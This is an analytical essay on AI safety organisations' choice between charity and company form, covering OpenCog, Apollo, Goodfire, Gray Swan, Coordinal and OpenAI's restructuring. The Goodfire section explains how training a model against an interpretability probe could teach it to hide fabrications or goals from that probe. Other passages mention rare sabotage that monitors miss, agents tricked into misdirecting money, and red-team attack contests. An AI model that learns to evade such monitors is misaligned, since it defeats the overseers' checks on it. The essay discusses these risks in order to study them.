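In 2008 code from Goertzel's company Novamente became the basis for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a charity, together provided the project's first funding. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) credits the institute with a decisive part in starting OpenCog.

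The institute gave Goertzel the title of Director of Research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He therefore held a post at a charity that was funding a project based on code from his own company, Novamente. A board should examine such an arrangement, but anyone could use OpenCog for free, so Novamente had no exclusive product to profit from. The institute received no shares, because an open-source project has none.

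The institute's support for OpenCog faded after Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson as its head, and it decided that the project no longer fitted its work. By 2010 the institute's researchers were not trying to build AI. They thought that anyone who built it without first proving the design safe would probably cause human extinction. Goertzel called this the "Scary Idea" and rejected it. Some people who shared the institute's view told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. He wanted to build simple AI systems, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of their ethics from the results.

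OpenCog continued without the institute. Because the code was public, a funder that changed its mind could stop paying but couldn't take the project back. A donor worried about dangerous AI might see that as a defect, since the institute had helped launch a project that it soon considered unsafe but couldn't stop.

Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University as a nonprofit in 2008. It began converting to a company in 2012, and in 2013 a for-profit benefit corporation, a legal form much like a PBC, took over the name. The university had no research to transfer, and its conversion was easier to justify on business grounds than a research lab's because people already paid to attend its courses. During the conversion, shortly before it had shareholders, the university acquired the Singularity Summit from a charity.

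### Whether the core work survived

Under Yudkowsky's 2000 rule, a true spin-off is something the core team can hand to other people while continuing its own work. By that standard, the two formal spin-offs from safety nonprofits look worse than Mechanize.

| Case | What happened to the original work | What the nonprofit got | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Most of Ought's staff left to work on the product | Shares | None that Ought reported; an independent board approved the sale |
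| Apollo Research | The research moved into the company | Payment at an outside valuation | None that Apollo reported; foundations knew it might happen |
| Mechanize | Epoch carried on without the founders | Nothing announced | Safety campaigners and people concerned for Epoch's donors |
| OpenCog | The institute turned to theory and dropped the project | No shares, since the code was free | The institute and its supporters came to oppose the approach |

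Ought transferred both its product, Elicit, and its team to a new company, which left little of the nonprofit to continue. Yudkowsky would have called this the interim product becoming the company, but he was thinking of products unrelated to an organisation's goal. Ought's board thought Elicit was the best way to reach its goal.

Apollo moved its researchers into the company along with the product. It follows the spirit of the rule by keeping a separate product team, so engineers can work on the monitoring tool while others study scheming. But both groups now answer to the same board and depend on the same investors. If the company ran out of money, the research would be at risk too, whereas a nonprofit that had only licensed the tool could look for new donors.

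Epoch AI, by contrast, lost three researchers and continued its work. In a later account of its mission, it described the same programme of public data and benchmarks, including FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test that OpenAI had commissioned. Epoch survived the departures because it had other staff and a purpose that didn't depend on Mechanize.

The rule is a good guide to whether the nonprofit's work will survive, but it doesn't cover what the new company does. A donor who wants more safety research could reasonably prefer Apollo's arrangement to Mechanize's, even though only Mechanize's meets the rule. Who controls the company and what its customers pay for matter more to that donor.

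## Whether selling a product pulls a safety company away from its mission

Goodfire, Gray Swan and Conjecture have been companies from the start, so they never had to buy research from a charity or risk disappointing donors. They sell tools for testing, monitoring or understanding AI. Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that a product that sold well would gradually take over the organisation that made it, but he was thinking of products unrelated to AI. A safety company hopes to avoid this by selling safety itself, which works as long as customers want the kind of safety the founders set out to provide.

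### Who pays for safety work

In Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* (July 2026), Carol and a colleague listed possible customers for AI safety work. AI labs, and businesses that use their models, buy security testing, software that watches AI agents and tools for looking inside models. Governments pay for advice and training. Individuals pay for research tools such as Elicit. Some sellers, such as the testing organisation METR, are charities.

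Most of these customers pay because AI failures cost them money. For example, an attacker could trick an AI agent that handles a business's accounts into sending money to the wrong place. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Meanwhile, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The founders of Aligned AI, another safety company, compared their planned product to bridge-design software, which engineers would buy even if no law required it, because they don't want their bridges to fall down.

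But customers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. Suppose a bank's AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost the bank $10 million and everyone else $90 million. A monitoring tool that halves the chance prevents $1 million of expected damage a year, but only $100,000 of that is damage to the bank. If the tool costs $300,000 a year to provide, the bank won't buy it, even though it would prevent more than three times that much expected damage.

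The law can change this. If courts made the bank pay for all the damage, the tool would be worth $1 million a year to it. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an April 2026 essay, compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which became a large industry once data breaches became expensive, and argues that AI policy could have the same effect. Liability would help least with the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction, the risk that MIRI and many other safety researchers worry about most.

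Some useful work has no natural buyer. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that AI labs underinvest in preparing a joint response to accidents because everyone would benefit but only a few would bear the costs. Manifund also sees basic research, public advocacy and work for those who can't pay, such as animals, as mainly work for charities. AI labs could easily afford to fund a watchdog, but Manifund thinks a watchdog probably shouldn't take their money.

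### The case for companies

The main argument for selling safety work is that customers give quick and honest feedback. Charities typically raise money every 3 to 12 months, according to Manifund, and grantmakers have to reason about what people in the future would want. A company can find out within days whether users want its product. Karnofsky made much the same argument to Tallinn in 2011.

Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people in AI safety, objects that customers want to improve their own lives immediately and usually don't care whether a purchase makes the world better. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes her warning that "Going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter." Under her post, a commenter who had served on charity boards replied that a test for dangerous AI achieves nothing unless labs adopt it, so selling the test is close to the real goal. Woods answered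 that a test could sell well and have nothing to do with the risk of extinction.

They were describing different ways to fail, and sales protect against only one of them. A model makes ordinary mistakes every day, so a customer soon learns whether a monitoring tool catches them. The same model might attempt sabotage only once in several years. Until it does, customers renew a tool that would miss the sabotage as often as one that would catch it.

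The feedback argument also supports charging for work more than it supports having shareholders. Manifund is itself a nonprofit, but it covers most of its costs with a 5 percent fee on donations made through its website. If donors stopped finding the site useful, it would run out of money much as a company would.

A second argument is that a company can fund its growth by reinvesting revenue and raising more capital as it succeeds, while grants pass through a small number of trusted people. Manifund expects funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of grantmakers can grow with it. The Longview employee who had discussed founders' pay with Carol's colleague instead concluded from the same forecast that this might be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious charity. Carol replied that grantmakers might be slow mainly because they fear funding harmful or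 low-quality projects, in which case more money wouldn't make them faster.

A company doesn't escape this problem entirely. Until it has revenue, it needs the trust of venture capitalists instead of grantmakers, as Manifund acknowledges.

Companies can also offer equity, which attracts people who wouldn't work in AI safety for a charity's salary. Carol's colleague saw this as an advantage because it brings talented people to important problems, whatever their motives. The Longview employee mostly agreed, but worried that such people might make the wrong decision when a lot of money was at stake.

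### Whether safety products speed up AI

One critic of safety companies argued that AI's mistakes usefully slow its adoption. If safety products made AI reliable, the critic said, governments and companies would hand more power to it, and labs would feel free to build more capable models sooner. A supporter replied that labs are racing for money and national security, and would race with or without better safety tools. The supporter conceded that fewer obvious mistakes might make it slightly harder to win public support for a pause.

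This reply leaves out where the labs' money comes from. The venture firm Madrona writes in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that it invested in Gray Swan because security problems are holding up the use of AI, with "capability waiting on one side, demand waiting on the other". If Madrona is right, better security will let businesses buy more AI, and the labs will have more to spend on their next models. That gives people who mainly fear more capable future models a reason to hesitate about Gray Swan's product. But the product will also prevent real attacks, so anyone more worried about criminals misusing today's AI agents should welcome it.

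### How a mission drifts

Mission drift happens when an organisation gradually replaces its purpose with whatever its funders or customers reward. For example, a company might sell a tool that detects when an AI model is deceiving its users. Its customers rarely see deception, but they complain about factual errors every week, so the company adds an error detector. The error detector sells better, investors ask about its sales, and the company hires engineers who want to work on it. When a big customer threatens to leave over a missing feature, the manager borrows two researchers from the deception team, and they never go back.

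Nobody in this example decided to abandon the original goal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and turned it into a company in January 2026, has said that such decisions are very easy to rationalise at the time. A founder who does this repeatedly can end up in what he called "some nasty path dependencies", where earlier choices make it hard to change course.

Supporters of companies answer that research charities drift as well. Charities may choose projects to get into prestigious conferences or please a grantmaker, and their leaders may want to expand the organisation for its own sake. Drift can also be an improvement. If the founders' first idea was bad, customers will push the company towards a better one by refusing to buy the product, whereas a charity might get grants for the same idea for several more years.

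Charities also drift from their missions, but they usually do less damage. Woods thought that the typical new charity achieves nothing, while the typical AI company founded for safety slightly raises the chance that AI kills everyone. A company that follows its customers may end up making AI more capable, because most buyers want more capable AI, whereas a charity that follows academic fashion produces papers that nobody needs.

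Another critic wrote that safety companies had a very bad record and almost always ended up making things worse. A supporter of safety companies accepted Anthropic as the strongest example of drift but did not know of enough other cases to call it a pattern. Citing an estimate that AI capabilities research gets about 250 times as much money as safety, the supporter concluded that the field should take more risks to find approaches that could do a lot of good. The ratio is a good reason to want more money for safety, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a company that drifts, because such a company moves its staff and money into capabilities research, which already has far more funding.

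### Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described it, when it raised its first $7 million, as a public benefit corporation making tools that let developers understand, edit and debug AI models. The company aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". In early 2025, its website gave its goal as a safe transition to a world with AGI. By 2026, it wanted "to make AI that can be understood, debugged, and shaped like software".

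Slogans are weak evidence of drift, even though the new wording sounds more commercial. Goodfire still called alignment "nonnegotiable" in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its February 2026 announcement of a $150 million investment. The company's choice of projects is better evidence. It now helps scientists extract knowledge from specialised AI models, and in one of these projects it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. This work is valuable and uses the same methods, but it is medical research rather than AI safety.

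More controversially, Goodfire has begun using interpretability to train models as well as to examine them. Researchers can build a small detector, called a probe, that reads a model's internal activity and signals when the model is making something up. Developers could then penalise the model whenever the probe gives a signal. The model might learn to stop making things up, or it might learn to keep making things up in a way the probe doesn't detect, which would leave developers with a probe that no longer works. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* discusses this risk, which worries safety researchers because they hope to use such tools to catch a deceptive model.

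Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. He reports in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that the company ran the probe on a copy of the model that stayed frozen during training. Goodfire halved the number of invented facts, and the probe could still detect them in the newly trained model. He also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and keeping a different set for testing.

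The result is encouraging, but researchers can check facts without the probe, so they would know if the model had learned to fool it. They have no such check for hidden goals, so if a model learned to conceal its goals from every available probe, the results might look just like success.

*themanxloiner's shortform* asked LessWrong users whether the $150 million was a big deal, and one replied that it would probably make interpretability harder overall. McGrath answered that he would support using the technique in risky cases, such as training a leading lab's newest model, only if someone found a strong way to keep training from spoiling the tests. He also thought the leading labs were highly unlikely to be Goodfire's main customers. He called them "terrible customers" because there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could develop the technique itself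 instead of paying for it. His critic expected one of them to buy the company.

OpenAI tried to buy Goodfire within the year. It considered paying over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be worth more on its own, according to a report summarised in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). February's investors had paid $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation included their money, they owned 12 percent, which would have been worth $600 million at a sale price of $5 billion. Goodfire's founders passed up a very profitable sale after about two years. They may have wanted to protect the mission or expected a higher price later.

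OpenAI became a partner anyway, announcing on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and the research group Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help debug them. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

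Apollo's agreement gives the public more, because its team of six will produce two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise promises independent findings for the public. Apollo is a company with venture investors, like Goodfire, but it still negotiated for public reports.

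Goodfire also still does research without an obvious customer. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes open AI models, described how Goodfire had used those models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. A month later Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought. One neuron in an old image-recognition model had seemed hopelessly confusing because it responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata found that it was responding to a V shape they share.

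Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture because researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Even if he is right, a company that cared only about this year's sales would be unlikely to have paid for such an essay. But basic research can also attract a buyer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

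Goodfire has therefore expanded well beyond its original debugging tools while continuing its research. The move into training matters most, because a reliable way to shape models would be worth far more to a lab than a way to inspect them. Training models this way could also weaken the inspection tools Goodfire was founded to build.

### Gray Swan and Conjecture

Gray Swan has changed less, partly because its founders made smaller promises. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter spent more than a decade at Carnegie Mellon University studying how AI systems fail under attack. They started the company because businesses lacked practical tools based on academic safety research, according to Pulse 2.0's *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform*. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) gives the company's mission as helping the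 world "use AI safely and securely". Its monitoring product, Cygnal, enforces security rules on AI models and agents while they work.

At Gray Swan, the product and the research support each other. The company runs Arena, a continuous contest in which more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals try to make AI models misbehave. They have produced over a million recorded attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train its products, according to FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier*. More customers give the company a reason to run more contests, which improve the product.

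This account of the founders' aims comes from coverage of a 2026 funding round, and a company can easily describe its past to fit its present. The labs are also among Gray Swan's customers, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. These close ties are no problem when Gray Swan sells the labs security, but they are a reason for caution if it publicly judges those labs.

Conjecture tried to make its product part of its safety research. Connor Leahy and two co-founders started the company in London in March 2022, and it had raised $25 million by December, according to Longterm Wiki. According to the company's website, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, its research agenda, Cognitive Emulation, aims to build AI with limited abilities that reasons in ways people can follow and control. In 2025 Conjecture was seeking partners for Tactics, a programming tool that lets users review every step an AI system takes.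 It called Tactics "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation".

On this description, Yudkowsky would have called Tactics a true spin-off, since the research needs it whether or not anyone buys it. A business customer may value the reviewable steps because they make errors easier to fix, without caring whether the method could control a much more intelligent AI. If sales and control ever required different designs, Conjecture would have to choose between them. But three years after its founding, the company was still advertising for partners, so finding customers may have been a bigger problem than meeting their demands.

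### Why Coordinal failed

Coordinal Research came under pressure to change its plans before it had any customers. Ronak Mehta and his co-founder wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report with a record of their work. According to the project's Manifund fundraising page, the team formed at Catalyze Impact, a programme for new AI safety organisations.

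In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (April 2025), Mehta's co-founder wrote that he had started with the idea of a company because he thought people who care about safety "give up too easily" on finding a business that helps. He also hoped to bring new money into the field. By then the two had been moving towards a nonprofit for two months. But they had no success with grants, and that spring an investor offered them $125,000 in return for future shares, so they set up a company.

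The money was less than it seemed, because more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors, and the rest can't pay two San Francisco salaries for more than six months. In the autumn they joined a start-up programme and worked on a product for overseeing AI agents. Mehta says that everyone in the programme's AI safety group learned that investors mostly wanted security software that sits between a business and the AI models it uses. Founders with other ideas had to give up much of their safety vision or live on grants until they had a working product.

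Mehta and his co-founder separated in October, and he went back to the original plan with a new partner, who left in January 2026. He then spent about $30,000 on computing in a month to improve his system's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. The system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, but a friend he showed the app to couldn't work out how to use it. In April the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, turned down his request for $1 million, citing a lack of research experience. By then the AI labs had built several of his features into their own coding tools.

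Mehta's story supports both sides of the argument about companies. He wrote that he had built the system for himself and shown it to almost nobody. Paying customers would have told him about the confusing interface a year earlier. On the other hand, he strayed from his plan for several months because of what investors wanted to fund, although he had no revenue to protect. Yudkowsky suspected in 2004 that the damage starts while a founder is still asking for money, and Mehta's case is a better example than he had at the time.

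Mehta did not think a charity would have solved the problem. In his view, safety charities depend on essentially one large funder, which favours established researchers and ideas the field already accepts. He also came to believe that small grants can do harm, because they keep a project alive without giving it enough money to succeed. The alignment start-up AISafety.com had failed earlier for partly similar reasons. In *Retrospective*, its founder blamed the rapid progress of language models and the usual difficulties of a start-up.

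### What would show that a company has drifted

The useful figures for judging whether a product is pulling a safety company away from its mission are how many people and how much computing power the company devotes to safety work that no customer ordered, and how those numbers change when money is short. A fall in research as a share of the company's work isn't enough to show that it is. If a company with 10 safety researchers hires 40 engineers for its product, research falls from all of its work to a fifth, but the same 10 people are still doing it. If five of the researchers then move to the product team to keep a customer happy, the company has cut its safety research in half.

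Outsiders can learn even more from what a company does when its mission conflicts with its revenue. It might publish a finding that embarrasses a large customer, or refuse a profitable contract that would make a dangerous model more capable. If it always does what the customer wants, it has probably drifted from its mission, whatever it claims publicly. This is hard to judge from outside, because companies rarely announce the contracts they refuse.

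Former employees often know the most about a company, so agreements that stop them from criticising it hide the best evidence. In the LessWrong discussion, McGrath's critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign such agreements and in some cases to keep them secret. McGrath replied that the agreements were no longer part of the company's standard paperwork. He didn't want to discuss the details, and accepted that Goodfire would lose some trust as a result.

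Three companies are too few to show how often safety companies drift, even with perfect information about them. If half of all safety companies drifted, three picked at random would still all stay on course one time in eight. If only one in ten did, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one of the three had drifted. These three weren't picked at random either. Goodfire and Gray Swan are well known because they raised a lot of money, and Coordinal because its founder was unusually willing to write about his mistakes. Goodfire was also barely two years old when it refused OpenAI's offer, and drift can take longer than that.

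A better estimate would take every safety company founded in a given year, including those that closed, and compare what each had promised with what it did five years later. Showing that selling products caused any departures from those promises would also require the same comparison for charities founded that year.

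## OpenAI, a nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI started as a charity in December 2015, and in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. When Ought and Apollo Research turned to investors, their charities had little left to do, but OpenAI's charity kept legal control of its company even though investors and staff came to own most of it.

### The charity and its shortage of money

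OpenAI's eleven founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They incorporated it in Delaware with the stated purpose of funding AI research and distributing the resulting technology for the public's benefit. They also told California's attorney general that the research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (Wiblin and Chan Loui, 2024), Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, pointed out that only the Delaware wording is the charity's legal purpose, and called the California wording more aspirational.

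According to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026), Musk argued that AGI was too dangerous for people with a profit motive to build, so a nonprofit should develop it. Yudkowsky had kept the Singularity Institute a charity partly because he feared that investors would interfere with the research. Musk's argument also treats the researchers' own shares as a danger.

OpenAI's founders hoped to raise $1 billion in donations. By 2019 they had raised about $130 million, according to Chan Loui, and that money had to pay for computing power and for researchers who could earn far more at Google. The founders thought the best AI researchers would not accept lower pay for the sake of the mission, although an expert witness at Musk's later trial testified that people at nonprofits customarily do.

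In August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent six weeks discussing a new structure but failed to agree on one. According to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla. He left in 2018. Brockman wrote in his journal about how he might make $1 billion for himself. His fortune came from the company rather than the charity, and Piedmont Exedra puts it at about $30 billion, more than any of Anthropic's seven founders holds.

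### How the capped returns worked

In 2019 the charity created a limited partnership, which it owned together with employees and some early investors. The partnership created OpenAI LLC, the company that did the work. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the LLC that year. The charity controlled both the partnership and the LLC through a third entity that had the sole right to manage them. The LLC warned investors that it might never make a profit, and advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

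Investors could still make a lot of money, up to a cap. With a cap of 100 times, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, and anything above that went to the charity. Suppose the $1 million bought 1 percent of a company worth $100 million, and later investors did not dilute it. The investor would reach the cap when the company was worth $10 billion. If the company grew to be worth $1 trillion and paid all of that out, the investor's 1 percent would come to $10 billion, of which the investor would keep $100 million and the charity would get $9.9 billion.

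Chan Loui says Microsoft had the same hundredfold cap, so its first $1 billion could return up to $100 billion. A hundredfold return in ten years requires growth of about 58 percent a year. In 2019, the limit would hardly have mattered to a venture fund hoping to triple its money. The cap was there in case AGI made OpenAI's owners richer than the owners of any previous company.

OpenAI said it could set lower caps on later investors' returns, and these were more restrictive. By October 2024 investors valued the company at $157 billion. Someone who invested at that valuation with a cap of, say, five times their investment would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $785 billion, and the company was worth more than that within two years.

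The charity's directors owed their legal duty to its mission, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". They could dismiss the chief executive or stop a project even if that lost investors money. OpenAI also reserved control of AGI for the charity, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Chan Loui saw a weakness in this promise, because somebody would have to announce that AGI had arrived, and everyone with a financial interest in the company would prefer to say it hadn't.

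Most charities that own a business own all or nearly all of it, as Chan Loui points out, so nobody else has much to lose from the charity's decisions. At OpenAI, outsiders had invested far more than the charity's assets, which were about $19 million in 2022. The company's 2024 valuation was about 8,000 times that amount.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

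Chan Loui thinks the employees' enthusiasm for Altman is easy to explain because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". The charity's original staff had moved to the company, so the charity had almost no employees left to take its side. When the board dismissed Altman, employees were expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. An employee with $2 million in shares who thought the dismissal gave the company a 50% chance of collapse faced an expected loss of $1 million.

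Employees also had motives other than money. The directors never gave them a convincing reason for the dismissal, and many admired Altman or believed in the work. Nobody can tell from the signatures which motive mattered most. But at an ordinary charity, employees who disagreed with the board would have had only their jobs to lose, and could not all have moved to a rich partner that already had a licence to use their employer's technology.

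The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it, but the board couldn't make the staff stay. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with nobody to run its models or build new ones, and Microsoft would have continued the research without any duty to the charity's mission.

### The plan to separate the charity from the company

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation. The charity would lose its power to direct the company and become a minority shareholder, giving money to "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Investors' returns would no longer be capped.

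OpenAI said it needed far more capital than a nonprofit could raise. Wiblin says investors don't want a board that can step in if it thinks the company is doing something bad for humanity. Some investors had addressed this in their contracts. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could cut back a large planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

The charity would have to receive a fair price for whatever it gave up, and people disagreed about what that price was. In late 2024 people were discussing $37.5 billion in shares, while Wiblin had heard that $80 billion might be fairer. By January 2025 the reported figure was about $30 billion. Musk then led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the charity's assets, and OpenAI turned them down.

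Part of the problem is that OpenAI was worth more to investors without the charity in charge. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion under a charity's control and $150 billion without it. If the valuer uses the lower figure, the investors get the extra $50 billion for nothing, although the charity created that value by giving up control. Wiblin thought the valuer should use the higher figure. He also doubted that any sum would be enough, because a foundation with $40 billion might have less influence over AGI than a board that could direct one of the companies most likely to build it. Chan Loui agreed, but thought that after November 2023 the board might already have lost that influence in practice, in which case it would do best to get as much money as possible.

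The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object on the charity's behalf. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's intentions but before the formal proposal. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired her own lawyers and financial advisers and worked with Rob Bonta of California. After the two pressed OpenAI to change the plan, it announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

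### What the charity kept and what it gave up

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The $130 billion is over three times the $37.5 billion under discussion a year earlier, but the company's value had also more than tripled. At the October 2024 valuation, 26 percent would have been worth $41 billion, so the charity's share ended up only slightly larger than the one discussed in late 2024. The attorneys general made a much bigger difference to the charity's powers, which it would have lost under the original plan, than to the size of its share.

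The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the foundation's powers over the company. The foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry votes for directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On other matters they can weigh the mission against profits, like the directors of any public benefit corporation.

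The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. Its chair, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director.

The table below draws on *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares OpenAI's new structure with its previous one. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes lawyers from two AI safety organisations.

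| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Over the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors; can block releases on safety grounds |
| Priority of the mission | Above profit | At best balanced with profit | Above profit on safety and security |
| Charity's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, as reported | 26%, plus the warrant |
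| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not mentioned | No special right |

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes against, a removal would need about 90 percent of the other votes. That is hard to reach, but it becomes easier each time new investors dilute the foundation's stake. Shareholders cannot choose the replacements, so if they removed directors for caring too much about the mission, the foundation could appoint similar ones.

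The foundation could also give up its powers voluntarily, by its board surrendering the Class N shares. The board must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to any change that would end the foundation's sole right to appoint directors. That would give him time to go to court, but he has no veto under the agreement.

In return for its larger stake, the foundation gave up the profits above the caps. Suppose, for illustration, that under the old terms investors and staff would have received 98 percent of the first $2 trillion OpenAI paid out, and the foundation would have received the other 2 percent and everything after that. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the foundation would have received $20 billion under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received about $8 trillion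 under the old terms and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the warrant is worth. Without counting the warrant, the new terms are better for the foundation if total payouts stay below about $2.6 trillion.

OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the warrant, so outsiders can't work out the real figure. But the founders had designed the caps for the case where OpenAI became enormously valuable, and the foundation would have received money from them only in that case. It exchanged that money for money it will receive if OpenAI is merely a very successful company.

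Microsoft also gained from the new terms. Its licence now covers AGI, which the old one did not. It also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

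### Whether the public won or lost

Not For Private Gain called the end of the charity's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created the company only to pay for the charity's work. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even the charity's remaining control was "illusory", since it had never imposed its values on the company. He has a point about the record up to then, as the board's one serious attempt to do so had ended with Altman's return.

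Jennings and Bonta could reply that they had to start from OpenAI's 2024 plan, in which the charity would have had no say over safety. They also turned some of OpenAI's promises into written terms that a court can enforce. Not For Private Gain accepts that the result is much better than the proposal. It adds that the attorneys general may now watch OpenAI more closely, because the company's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

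OpenAI defended its capped-profit structure in court by arguing that nobody could build advanced AI on donations, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Wiblin and Chan Loui, though critics of the restructuring, agree that a purely charitable OpenAI would have become irrelevant. OpenAI's early donations would not cover a month of its computing costs today.

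This is a good argument for the 2019 company but a weaker one for the 2024 proposal. OpenAI had already reached a valuation of $157 billion with the caps and the charity's full control in place, and investors kept investing after the attorneys general made it keep the charity in charge. By September 2026 later investment had diluted the foundation's stake to about 22.5 percent, but it was worth close to $200 billion. The caps may have put off the largest investors, but the charity's power to appoint directors and stop releases evidently did not.

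The argument also holds only if OpenAI has to be the one to build AGI. Its mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. A charity that meant to keep this promise might sometimes decide to raise less money and let another project build AGI first.

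### The first year of the new powers

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and he said nobody had objected. This is the best evidence that the charity's control is more than a formality, although OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

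Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements in September and found less reason for confidence. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them check on the company. The foundation still had no chief executive. The public did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs before that summer's security breaches.

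Every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Under the agreements, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second director who served only the foundation, but as of September it had not named one. The two directors it had added that summer joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an important OpenAI customer.

The foundation and the company have nearly the same directors, so the foundation's directors mostly appoint and supervise themselves. They must attend a yearly training session on their separate duties to each organisation, but training cannot ensure that they will oppose a decision they have already made as directors of the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The foundation plans to give away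 at least $1 billion in a year, but the attorneys general had asked it to supervise the company as well.

### Musk's lawsuit

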